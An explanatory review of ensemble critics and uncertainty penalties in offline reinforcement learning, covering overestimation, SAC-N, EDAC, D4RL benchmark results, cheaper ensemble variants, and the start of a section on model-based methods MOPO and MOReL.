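# Large critic ensembles and disagreement penalties in continuous control and offline reinforcement learning

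## How a policy learns from a critic, and how critic errors mislead it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by collecting rewards. In the usual set-up for robots and other continuous control problems, one neural network, the policy, picks actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Because the policy is trained to pick actions with high estimates, it tends to pick ones the critic has overestimated. A popular remedy is to train several critics from different random starts (an ensemble) and lower the value of any action on which their estimates disagree. Researchers still dispute why this helps. Disagreement may mark where the estimates are wrong, so that the penalty keeps the policy away from those actions. Or the penalty may only lower values, making the policy more cautious without identifying which estimates are wrong.

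### Returns, critics and policies

At each step the policy receives a state s, such as the joint angles and velocities of a simulated walking robot, and chooses an action a, such as the torques for its motors. The environment then supplies a reward r and the next state s′. The return is the sum of all rewards from that point on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

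Nobody can hand the critic a list of correct Q-values. It learns instead from a consistency rule, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, use in its standard form: an action is worth the reward it earns plus the discounted worth of whatever the policy does next. Training therefore moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards a training target,

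y = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic values the next action at 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and if the critic currently puts Q(s, a) at 5.5, the update nudges it upwards. Only the 1 in that sum is an observation. The rest comes from the critic itself (in practice from a slowly updated copy, which steadies training).

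Critic updates alternate with policy updates. If there were only a handful of possible actions, a program could compare their Q-values and take the best. A motor torque can take any value in a range, so the policy follows the critic's slope instead. Writing φ for the policy's parameters and π(s) for the action it picks, the update direction is

∇φ J = E[ ∇a Q(s, a) · ∇φ π(s) ], evaluated at a = π(s).

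The first factor is how the critic's estimate changes with the action, and the second is how the action changes with the policy's parameters. If the policy applies a torque of 0.3 and the critic's estimate rises with more torque, the next update makes the policy apply slightly more. In theory Q is the true value function, but in practice the critic's estimate is used in its place. If that estimate rises towards a torque that nobody has tried, the updates move the policy towards that torque.

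Most methods that use large ensembles build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues developed in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). SAC adds a bonus to the reward for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, so the policy learns to pursue return while acting as randomly as possible. It also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in both the training target and the policy update. Fujimoto and colleagues had proposed this minimum to curb overestimation. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn even a 21-dimensional humanoid task with one critic, but learned significantly faster with two.

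### Why overestimates grow

Suppose ten actions are each truly worth 5, and the critic's estimates of them have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.5, so picking the action with the highest estimate leads to an overestimate even though each estimate is unbiased.

This overestimation was already known in problems with a short list of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, it also occurs in the less obvious case where a policy takes only small steps up a slope. Their proof compares a small policy update along the critic's slope with one along the true slope. The first raises the critic's estimate at least as much as the second, while the second does at least as well in true value. So unless the critic's estimates were already too low on average, they end up too high for the updated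 policy. They also tested DDPG, an older single-critic algorithm, on simulated hopping and walking tasks. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the discounted return the policy earned over 1,000 episodes.

The training target for each state contains the critic's estimate for the next state, so an inflated estimate also raises the estimates for earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that the critic's error after a round of updates is at most the new error made in that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state. If every round adds an error of up to δ, the total can approach δ/(1 − γ) in the worst case, which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. They also mapped the errors directly in a small grid world and found that ordinary training targets carried large errors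 from barely visited regions into regions with plenty of data.

Unlike overestimates, underestimates seldom enter a target, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates. For this reason, Fujimoto and colleagues judged a critic that errs low far preferable to one that errs high. The same asymmetry is the basic argument for pessimism, the deliberate use of a value estimate below the ensemble's average. It justifies lowering estimates in general but does not determine where to lower them.

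### Learning from a fixed dataset

In online learning, the policy acts in the environment while it trains, which limits the harm from critic errors. If the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it and gets less reward than predicted, and the new data lowers the estimate. Overestimates can even be useful, because they lead the policy to explore parts of the environment where it has little data.

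Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction. The policy learns from a fixed dataset that some other policy or person collected, with no further contact with the environment. The danger lies in out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions unlike those the dataset contains for similar states. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, point out exactly where these enter. The states in the training targets all come from the dataset, so the critic never has to value an unfamiliar state during training. The next action a′ comes from the policy, and the policy changes all the time in search of higher estimates. If it can produce an action that the critic wrongly rates very highly, it will learn to do so, and nothing in the dataset contradicts it. (Once the finished policy runs in the environment, it can drift into unfamiliar states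 as well.)

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how severe this is by training two DDPG agents side by side on the simulated hopper. One agent collected data in the environment, and both learned from that data with the same algorithm. The offline agent, which collected no data, did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other agent's stayed stable. The problem persisted when the offline agent learned from a large, varied dataset collected by a noisier agent. It also persisted with a million steps of expert data, where the offline agent soon began choosing non-expert actions that its critic overrated.

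SAC fails in the same way, even with its two critics. Kumar and colleagues trained it on fixed expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's returns were negative while its Q-values grew to very large positive numbers, and adding more data did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues describe the typical learning curve as "unlearning", in which the true return first improves and then falls sharply as training continues. Unlearning resembles overfitting, except that a larger dataset does not reduce it. They also note that plain actor-critic methods can do very well when the dataset comes from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, since no action is then out of distribution. This fits the diagnosis that the failure comes from gaps in the data around the actions the policy favors, and that the skill of whoever collected the data matters much less.

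### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the evidence on offline methods comes from one family of tests. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released a set of standard datasets, each paired with a simulator in which researchers can run the finished policy and measure its true return, the reward it actually collects. The tasks that matter most for ensemble methods are three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and each comes with several datasets:

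| Dataset | How its makers collected it |
| --- | --- |
| random | ran a randomly initialised policy |
| medium | trained SAC online, stopped early, and recorded a million steps from the half-trained policy |
| medium-replay | kept everything SAC had experienced on its way to the medium level |
| medium-expert | mixed equal amounts of expert and weaker data |
| expert | recorded trajectories from an expert policy |

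The first four descriptions come from Fu and colleagues; the last follows *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers all five. Random data includes many actions but few good ones. Expert data includes a narrow range of good actions, so the critic has to extrapolate to all others. Early algorithms had difficulty with mixtures. Although half of the medium-expert data came from an expert, they did roughly as well on it as on medium data, except on Hopper.

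To compare tasks with different reward scales, D4RL uses a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A policy that acts at random scores 0. For these three robots, a score of 100 matches a policy that SAC learned online, and a score of 50 means a return halfway between theirs. A policy that outperforms the SAC policy scores above 100. The medium and medium-expert sets are still in use, for instance in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

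### What disagreement might reveal

If critic errors come from gaps in the data, a method needs a way to find those gaps. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, critics trained on many examples of it will all estimate a value near 5. If they have seen one example or none, their estimates depend on their random starting weights and may vary widely. Disagreement between critics should therefore track epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this reasoning when it penalises critics' deviation from their mean. According to Levine and colleagues, different random starting weights are enough to make critics trained on the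 same data differ usefully, and resampling the dataset for each critic has generally added little.

Critic ensembles usually penalize disagreement by using the lower confidence bound, which is the ensemble mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with online exploration, where algorithms often add the standard deviation to seek out unfamiliar actions. Subtracting requires more accurate uncertainty estimates than adding does. An exploring agent that misjudges its uncertainty wastes some time before correcting the mistake. Offline, Levine and colleagues warn, underestimating uncertainty lets the policy exploit errors, and overestimating it stops the policy from learning.

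Ordinary SAC already penalises disagreement between its two critics, because it uses the lower of their estimates. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so the lower estimate equals the mean minus one standard deviation.

An example shows how the rules differ. In some state, three critics assign values of 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9 to a familiar action, and 8, 3 and 1 to an unfamiliar one.

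| Rule | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First critic alone | 5.1 | 8.0 | unfamiliar |
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.0 | familiar |
| Minimum | 4.9 | 1.0 | familiar |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 4.9 | 1.1 | familiar |

A policy that uses only the first critic takes the unfamiliar action and also passes the 8 back into its training targets. Averaging the critics prevents this without a penalty. The penalty matters if the critics instead value the unfamiliar action at 8, 6 and 4. The mean is then 6.0, higher than the familiar action's 5.0, but the minimum (4.0) and the lower confidence bound (about 4.4) still rank the familiar action higher.

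Whether that caution helps depends on the true return of the unfamiliar action, which the critics can only estimate. The penalty prevents a mistake if the true return is 2, but keeps the policy from choosing a better action if it is 7. If all three critics make the same error and estimate 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9 for an action whose true return is 2, their estimates hardly differ, and every rule in the table selects that action.

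Researchers have responded to this problem with three views of what ensembles contribute. An and colleagues, who developed SAC-N and EDAC, argue that disagreement indicates unreliable estimates and that a policy should be penalized for it. MOPO and MOReL apply a similar idea to learned models of the environment. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced REDQ, uses the ensemble to control the bias of the training targets. The third view is that an explicit penalty is unnecessary because training can limit the critic's errors in other ways.

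## The case for penalising critic disagreement: SAC-N and EDAC

Before SAC-N, most offline methods kept the policy close to the dataset, some by penalising it for choosing actions unlike the recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which then had the best results on D4RL, adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers its estimates for actions it currently rates highly and raises them for actions in the dataset. The size of the reduction does not depend on how well the critic can predict that action's value.

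An and colleagues thought this caution too broad. If a dataset contains torques of 0.2 and 0.4, a neural network may predict the value of a torque of 0.3 quite well, even though the data lack it. A method that discourages every unfamiliar action gives up whatever return 0.3 would have brought. They proposed penalising an action only to the extent that the critics disagree about its value.

### SAC-N

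SAC-N is soft actor-critic with N critics in place of two. For each transition in the dataset, the algorithm draws a next action a′ from the current policy and computes one shared target,

y = r + γ [ minⱼ Q′ⱼ(s′, a′) − β log π(a′ | s′) ],

where Q′ⱼ is the slowly updated copy of critic j and the last term is SAC's entropy bonus with weight β. Every critic i then takes a gradient step to reduce its own squared error, (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)². The policy takes a step to increase

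minⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) − β log π(a | s)

for actions that it draws itself in the dataset's states.

Using the minimum in the policy update steers the policy away from actions that even one critic rates poorly. Using it in the target also lowers the estimate of any earlier action that leads to a state where the value of the policy's chosen action is uncertain. These reductions add up along a trajectory, just as overestimates do.

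Chen and colleagues found, while developing REDQ, that taking the minimum over many critics harms online learning. In offline learning, however, An and colleagues raised returns on halfcheetah-medium and hopper-medium well above CQL's by adding critics and changing nothing else in the algorithm.

### The minimum as a lower confidence bound

To explain this, An and colleagues treat the critics' estimates for a given state and action as N independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The expected minimum of the draws is then approximately

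E[ minⱼ Qⱼ ] ≈ m − c(N) σ, with c(N) = Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and π is the number 3.14 (not the policy). The right-hand side is a lower confidence bound, with the number of critics setting the multiple of the standard deviation:

| Critics (N) | Coefficient c(N) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.60 |
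| 10 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.03 |

The minimum underestimates for the same reason that the maximum overestimates. On average, the lowest of ten unbiased estimates is too low by as much as the highest is too high. The entry for two critics is consistent with the fact that the lower of two estimates always equals their mean minus one standard deviation. That standard deviation is calculated from the two estimates themselves, and is usually smaller than the σ in the formula, which is the standard deviation of the distribution they came from.

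Suppose σ is 0.2 for a familiar action and 2 for an unfamiliar one. With ten critics, taking the minimum lowers the familiar action's estimate by about 0.3 and the unfamiliar one's by 3.1. With 500 critics, the reductions are 0.6 and 6.1. An unfamiliar action whose average estimate is 4 points higher therefore still ranks above the familiar one with ten critics, but below it with 500. If the critics agreed about the unfamiliar action as closely as about the familiar one, even 500 critics would lower its estimate by only 0.6, a selectivity that CQL lacks.

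The coefficient grows slowly with the number of critics, so adding critics is an inefficient way to increase pessimism. Going from 10 critics to 500 does not quite double the penalty.

Real critics are not independent draws either, because they learn from the same data and train towards a shared target, which can distort what their disagreement measures. If the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ, the expected minimum becomes m − c(N) σ √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 the penalty is half as large as it would be for independent critics, and adding more critics does not reveal the error they share.

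### Where the penalty falls

An and colleagues next checked whether taking the minimum penalises unfamiliar actions more. They trained SAC with ten critics on halfcheetah-medium and measured the penalty as the ensemble's mean estimate minus its lowest. For states in the dataset, they compared actions from the policy that had collected the data with actions drawn uniformly at random. Averaged over four seeds, the random actions received a much larger penalty throughout training. The penalty closely followed the standard deviation of the critics' estimates, as the Gaussian formula predicts, and the gap between the two kinds of action widened with more critics.

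The best figures for the size of the effect come from measurements of EDAC, the second algorithm, on walker2d-expert. The critics' standard deviation averaged 1.2 on the dataset's actions and 10.5 on random ones. With ten critics, the penalty formula gives penalties of about 1.9 and 16.4, compared with an average Q-value of 392.

Uniformly random torques are an easy test, though. A policy that follows the critics' gradient starts near the recorded actions and changes in small steps, so the critics' disagreement about actions just outside the data matters more, and experiments on Hopper showed a weakness there.

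### Why Hopper needed hundreds of critics

On hopper-medium, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably. An and colleagues looked for the reason in the critics' action gradients, the directions in which each critic's estimate rises fastest as the action changes. When even the two least similar gradients in the ensemble pointed nearly the same way, the policy did badly. Part of this correlation between gradient similarity and poor performance is automatic, since a larger ensemble has more pairs and its least similar pair will usually differ more, so the geometric argument is stronger.

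Take a recorded action a on which all critics agree, and move a short distance k away from it in the direction of a unit vector w. Over short distances each critic is close to linear, so

Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k ⟨w, gⱼ⟩,

where gⱼ is critic j's action gradient at a and ⟨w, gⱼ⟩ is its slope in the direction w. The variance of the estimates across the ensemble is then

Var[ Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ] ≈ k² wᵀ V w,

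where V is the covariance matrix of the gradients. If the gradients nearly coincide, V is close to zero in some direction, and the critics go on agreeing as the policy moves off the data that way.

Critics tend to disagree least in the direction the policy moves, as a two-dimensional example shows. Three critics have gradients of length 1, pointing at −10, 0 and 10 degrees. The policy moves along the mean gradient, at 0 degrees, where the three slopes are 0.985, 1 and 0.985. After a distance k, the average estimate has risen by 0.99k and the standard deviation is only about 0.007k. At right angles to the mean gradient the standard deviation is 0.14k, twenty times larger, but the policy does not move that way because the average estimate does not rise. Along the policy's path, the lowest of the three estimates rises by 0.985k, so taking the minimum barely slows the policy, even if the slope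 that the critics share is an error.

If the three gradients point 120 degrees apart, the standard deviation is about 0.71k in every direction. Whichever way the policy moves, at least one critic's estimate falls by 0.5k or more, so the minimum falls too, and the recorded action becomes a local maximum of the pessimistic estimate.

Two results in the paper generalise the example. Both assume that every gradient has length 1. Lemma 1 concerns the total variance, which is the sum of V's eigenvalues (the variances along its principal directions). With ḡ for the average gradient,

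total variance = 1 − ‖ḡ‖².

This follows from expanding the squares, which gives 1 − ‖ḡ‖² for the average of ‖gⱼ − ḡ‖², since the average of ‖gⱼ‖² is 1. For the gradients at −10, 0 and 10 degrees, the average has length 0.99 and the total variance is 0.02. For the gradients 120 degrees apart, the average is zero and the total variance is 1.

Proposition 1 starts from the least similar pair of gradients. If their cosine similarity is 1 − ε, there is a direction w_min in which

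Var[ Qⱼ(s, a + k w_min) ] ≤ (1/|A|) · ((N − 1)/N) · k² ε,

where |A| is the number of action dimensions. The proof takes three steps:

1. Every pair has a similarity of at least 1 − ε, so ‖ḡ‖² is at least 1 − ε(N − 1)/N.
2. By Lemma 1, the total variance is at most ε(N − 1)/N.
3. That total is a sum of |A| eigenvalues, none of them negative, so the smallest is at most the total divided by |A|.

In the first example, ε is 0.06, so the bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.14k in the least-penalised direction. The actual figure is only 0.007k, so the proposition understates the problem there. The unit-length assumption has the opposite effect, because real gradients also differ in length. This adds some disagreement along a shared direction, which is omitted from both the example and the proposition.

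### EDAC

The smallest eigenvalue of V is the variance in the least-penalised direction, so the obvious remedy is to train the critics to make it larger. Computing it takes an iterative procedure, however, and back-propagating through that procedure is slow. An and colleagues maximise the total variance instead. By Lemma 1, this means shrinking the average gradient, which comes down to making the gradients less similar pair by pair. Their loss is

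J_ES = E[ (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ ],

averaged over the dataset's states and actions, with each product a cosine similarity. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds this loss, with a weight η, to the critics' squared error and otherwise leaves SAC-N alone. At η = 0 the two algorithms are the same. The sum over pairs follows from the length of the summed gradient, so the extra cost grows only in proportion to N.

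Maximising the total variance does not guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue is also maximised. The paper's appendix argues that at the maximum the gradients spread evenly over all directions, which makes every eigenvalue equal to 1/|A|, the highest value the smallest one can have. But the total variance can reach its maximum without an even spread. If two critics' gradients point left and two point right, the average is zero and the total variance is 1, its maximum, yet the gradients do not vary in the vertical direction, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Such an arrangement is unlikely with 50 randomly initialised critics and Hopper's three motors.

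Tasks with many action dimensions are harder. The gradients of N critics can differ from their average in at most N − 1 independent directions. An and colleagues used EDAC with 20 critics on the pen-turning task, in which a simulated robotic hand has 24 degrees of freedom. At any recorded action, small moves in at least five independent directions therefore produce no disagreement, to first order.

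The effect on Hopper was still large. With 50 critics, adding the diversity loss at η = 1 raised the policy's score from 7.3 to 101.6 on hopper-medium and from 2.3 to 110.1 on hopper-expert. Since the data and the number of critics were the same, this is strong evidence that SAC-N's trouble on Hopper came from critics agreeing too closely near the data.

### Results on D4RL

An and colleagues compared the methods on 18 datasets, six for each of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Besides the five kinds described earlier, they used full-replay, which contains everything SAC experienced on its way to expert level. They trained each method for three million steps with four seeds, choosing N and η by dataset, and ran CQL again themselves. These are some of the normalised scores:

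| Dataset | SAC | CQL (reproduced) | SAC-N | EDAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| walker2d-medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| walker2d-expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 115.1 |
| halfcheetah-random | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| halfcheetah-full-replay | 86.8 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Average of all 18 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

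The gain over CQL came mostly from datasets that a mediocre policy had collected, where staying close to the data limits a method's performance most. EDAC's advantage over SAC-N is that it needs fewer critics. On the Hopper datasets, SAC-N needed 200 to 500, while EDAC needed fewer than 50 to reach similar scores (the reported runs used 50).

Plain SAC did slightly better than both methods on halfcheetah-random and halfcheetah-full-replay. Both datasets contain a wide range of actions, so extra pessimism helps little.

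Two further experiments support the claim that selectivity matters. In the first, An and colleagues measured how far each policy's actions were from the recorded actions in the medium datasets. Policies from SAC-N and EDAC covered a wider range of distances than CQL's and scored higher. In the second, increasing the number of critics in CQL from two to 100 lowered its score from 61.9 to 43.7 on hopper-medium and from 46.9 to 43.7 on halfcheetah-medium. A larger ensemble therefore does not improve every algorithm. CQL already lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions, so taking the minimum over 100 critics adds unnecessary caution.

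The two algorithms differed more on the robotic hand. On the pen-human dataset, which has only 25 human demonstrations (5,000 transitions), SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1. CQL scored 35.2 when An and colleagues ran it and 55.8 in its original paper. Every method scored close to zero on most of the other robotic hand tasks, which involve hammering, opening a door and moving a ball.

An independent reimplementation confirmed the strong results on the simulated robots but not on pen-human. In *CORL*, a library of offline algorithms, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) ran ten methods on nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. EDAC had the highest average score, 92.9, and SAC-N averaged 83.5. On hopper-medium, SAC-N's final policies scored only 40.8, although the same runs had reached 101.8 at their best, so even a very large ensemble did not prevent the policy from getting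 worse. EDAC's final score on pen-human was 5.1.

The case for the penalty is weaker outside these locomotion tasks. Across all the hand datasets, Tarasov and colleagues measured average scores of 12.4 for SAC-N, 18.8 for EDAC and 48.2 for plain imitation of the recorded actions. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, the final policies of both methods scored zero on all six datasets, although SAC-N led on simpler mazes with a point-like agent. Human demonstrations and narrow expert data cover little of the action space, and on such data penalising critic disagreement evidently protects the policy less well than imitation does.

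### Does EDAC find disagreement or create it?

SAC-N's critics differ only in their random initialisation, so any disagreement left after training is a by-product of fitting the data. EDAC's loss instead pushes the critics' gradients apart at every recorded action, however much data there is nearby and whether or not the gradient they shared was correct. If the gradients spread perfectly evenly, the standard deviation of the critics' values at distance k from a recorded action is k/√|A| in every direction, so it depends only on that distance. A sceptic can fairly say that this brings back the rule the method was meant to replace, a penalty for leaving the data.

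Some of the disagreement between critics always has to come from outside the data. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ensemble can minimise its critic loss with every member giving the same estimate, unless something else keeps the members apart. Random starting weights keep them apart in SAC-N, and the diversity loss does so more forcefully in EDAC. The data reduce disagreement. If the dataset contains torques of 0.2 and 0.4 in similar states, every critic has to fit the values of both, so the slopes between those two points cannot differ much even with a large diversity weight η, provided the squared error still dominates the loss. Disagreement remains where the data do not determine the slope, which is where a penalty should apply.

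An experiment by An and colleagues supports part of this reply. On walker2d-expert they replaced the diversity loss with a cruder one that directly raised the variance of the critics' estimates for recorded actions:

| Method | Return | Std. dev. on recorded actions | Std. dev. on random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance term, weight 100 | 20 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Variance term, weight 200 | 368 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
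| EDAC | 5,236 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

With a weight of 50, the Q-values grew until they overflowed. Disagreement helped only when it was greater for random actions than for recorded ones. EDAC widened this gap by making the critics' slopes differ while the critics still fitted the values at the recorded actions.

But some results in the same paper favour the sceptic. On hopper-random, EDAC scored 25.3 with η = 0, 6.7 with η = 1 and 1.9 with η = 5. If data removed the disagreement that the loss imposes, the loss should do the least harm on a dataset with such a wide range of actions, but it did the most there. On hopper-medium-replay, another varied dataset, the score dropped from 101.0 at η = 1 to 20.6 at η = 5. An and colleagues conclude that the loss makes the policy prefer recorded actions, which hurts when those actions are poor. EDAC's penalty is probably best understood as a mixture of uncertainty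 and distance from the data, with a larger share of distance as η grows.

Later work has imposed disagreement more explicitly. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) trains critics on two datasets, one from the normal environment and one from a designer-supplied "repulsive" environment. On the normal data, each critic fits its training target as usual. On the repulsive data, an extra loss pushes each critic away from its own target, so the ensemble agrees in the first environment and disagrees in the second. Disagreement then detects conditions that the designers specified in advance. How reliably it detects other conditions depends on how well the repulsive data represent what the policy will encounter.

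### Getting the same effect with fewer critics

Hundreds of critics cost less than one might expect, because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. On hopper-medium, An and colleagues measured the time for a thousand training steps and the memory required:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 steps | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N, 500 critics | 44.1 | 5.1 |
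| EDAC | 30.8 | 1.8 |

Comparing methods by time per step can be misleading if one needs more steps. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) measured how long each method took to come within two points of its published score. EDAC took about as long as SAC-N, which needed up to nine hours on some datasets. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (2025) still described training time as an unsolved problem for methods that combine ensembles with imitation.

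Much of that time was due to how the algorithms were programmed. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, rewrote them as fully compiled code. A million updates on halfcheetah-medium-expert then took 7.7 minutes for SAC-N and 20.8 for EDAC, compared with 98.8 and 113.0 minutes with CORL. EDAC was slower here because its diversity loss adds computation to every step, while SAC-N does not need a large ensemble on this dataset (An and colleagues used ten critics for both methods).

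Nikulin and colleagues removed the diversity loss and enlarged the batch instead. Their version of SAC-N computes each update from 10,000 transitions instead of the usual 256, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of that increase, about 6. It averaged 93.4 on nine datasets, level with EDAC and slightly above SAC-N's 92.6, and trained about four times faster on average. It also used more memory, up to 5.4 GB. On hopper-medium, large batches alone were not enough, even with 50 critics, but adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network, gave strong results with only 25. On halfcheetah-medium, layer normalisation made the policy too cautious and lowered the score by almost 10 points.

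Their explanation for the speed-up raises a problem for the uncertainty view. As SAC-N trains, the critics' standard deviation settles on recorded actions but keeps growing for a very long time on random ones. Large batches only widen this gap sooner. On two datasets, SAC-N with the same number of critics took up to ten million steps to reach ratios between the two standard deviations similar to those from large-batch training. The dataset does not change during training, so if the standard deviation measured only the uncertainty left by the data, it should not keep rising. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on when training stops as well as on what the dataset contains.

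Another way to save is to let the critics share most of their weights. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, each layer has one common weight matrix W, and critic k multiplies it entry by entry with a simple matrix made from two vectors of its own:

Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖ sₖᵀ).

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate critics need about 655,000 weights, while the shared version needs about 71,000. The vectors start with random signs, which makes the critics differ without a diversity loss. Training still uses the minimum over all the critics. The policy's objective also includes an imitation term, with a weight chosen for each dataset.

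This network averaged 83.6 on 15 datasets, against 71.2 for EDAC. The comparison overstates the network's advantage because EDAC used only ten critics, even on Hopper, where An and colleagues had used 50. On hopper-medium-expert, the restricted EDAC scored 58.1, while An and colleagues had reported 110.7. Their published EDAC scores for the same 15 datasets average 82.9, so the shared network roughly matches EDAC with less computation.

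Two methods from 2026 still penalise disagreement but drop the minimum over separate critics. One of them, *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), adjusts for differences in scale between tasks, since a standard deviation of 0.5 may be large in one task and trivial in another. It uses a held-out part of the dataset to measure how badly the ensemble's value estimates violate the consistency rule from one step to the next, then divides the disagreement by a high quantile of those violations. States with high scaled disagreement get a more cautious value estimate, and the training target also subtracts κ standard deviations. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine datasets, against 92.9 for EDAC, and used roughly a tenth of the memory (Upadhyay measured 250 MB for UNIQ and estimated 2,500 MB for EDAC).

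No single κ suited every task. In a test with one seed, κ = 1 gave 77.4 on walker2d-medium but 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay. For the main results on hopper-medium-replay, Upadhyay set κ to zero, which removed the subtraction, and the method scored 101.6, slightly more than EDAC.

Chenreddy and Delage object to taking the minimum over critics separately for each action. Suppose one critic values two actions at 5 and 1, and another values them at 1 and 5. A policy that chooses each action half the time is worth 3 under either critic, but SAC-N takes the minimum of 1 for each action and so values the policy at 1. Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minima with a set of plausible value combinations, such as an ellipsoid around the ensemble's average, and use the worst combination in the set for the current policy. SAC-N is the special case in which the set is a box. One version replaces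 the ensemble with a single network that takes an additional random input and directly supplies the average and the shape of the ellipsoid.

Their tests used tasks with a few discrete actions, so the results may not carry over to continuous control. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, SAC-N scored 69 and the ellipsoid versions 97 when trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. A score of 100 matches a policy trained online. With 100,000 transitions, SAC-N scored 98 and the ellipsoid versions 104 to 107. Taking separate minima lowers scores most when data are scarce and the critics disagree widely.

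## The case for penalising model uncertainty: MOPO and MOReL

SAC-N and EDAC penalise uncertainty about an action's long-run value. MOPO and MOReL, two algorithms from 2020, instead penalise uncertainty about the state that the action leads to. Both train networks, called dynamics models, to predict the next state from the current state and action, then train a policy on experience simulated by those models. Each has a proof that a suitable penalty limits how much the policy can gain from the model's errors. But the proofs assume a measure of model error that neither algorithm can compute, so the code uses substitutes that the proofs do not cover.

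### Training a policy inside a learned model

A dynamics model is trained by supervised learning to predict the next recorded state from a recorded state and action. Unlike a critic's training target, this target is purely observed, so the model's errors do not feed back into training. They do feed back into the model's inputs during a rollout, when the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the predicted state becomes the model's next input. A slightly wrong prediction gives the model an input slightly less like its training data, which tends to make the next prediction worse.

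MOPO builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimization), an online algorithm that Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO trains an ensemble of networks, each of which outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a state at random from the recorded data.
2. Run the current policy from there for k steps, using a randomly chosen ensemble member for each prediction.
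3. Store the imagined transitions.
4. Update SAC's policy and critics on them.

Because the rollouts start from recorded states, a few steps are enough to cover late stages of a task as well as early ones.

The policy favours errors in the model for the same reason it favours errors in a critic. Suppose a model of Hopper wrongly predicts that the robot gains speed by leaning far forward, when it would actually fall. Leaning then earns a high return inside the model, and training moves the policy towards it. This is called model exploitation. In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) compare the return inside the model to a training score and the true return to a test score. The comparison is imperfect because a new policy also changes which states the model has to predict.

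Offline, MBPO cannot record the fall and use it to retrain the model, as it would online. In *MOReL*, Kidambi et al. (2020) trained policies inside a learned model with no safeguard. The policies at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d their true return could drop quickly after a few hundred updates.

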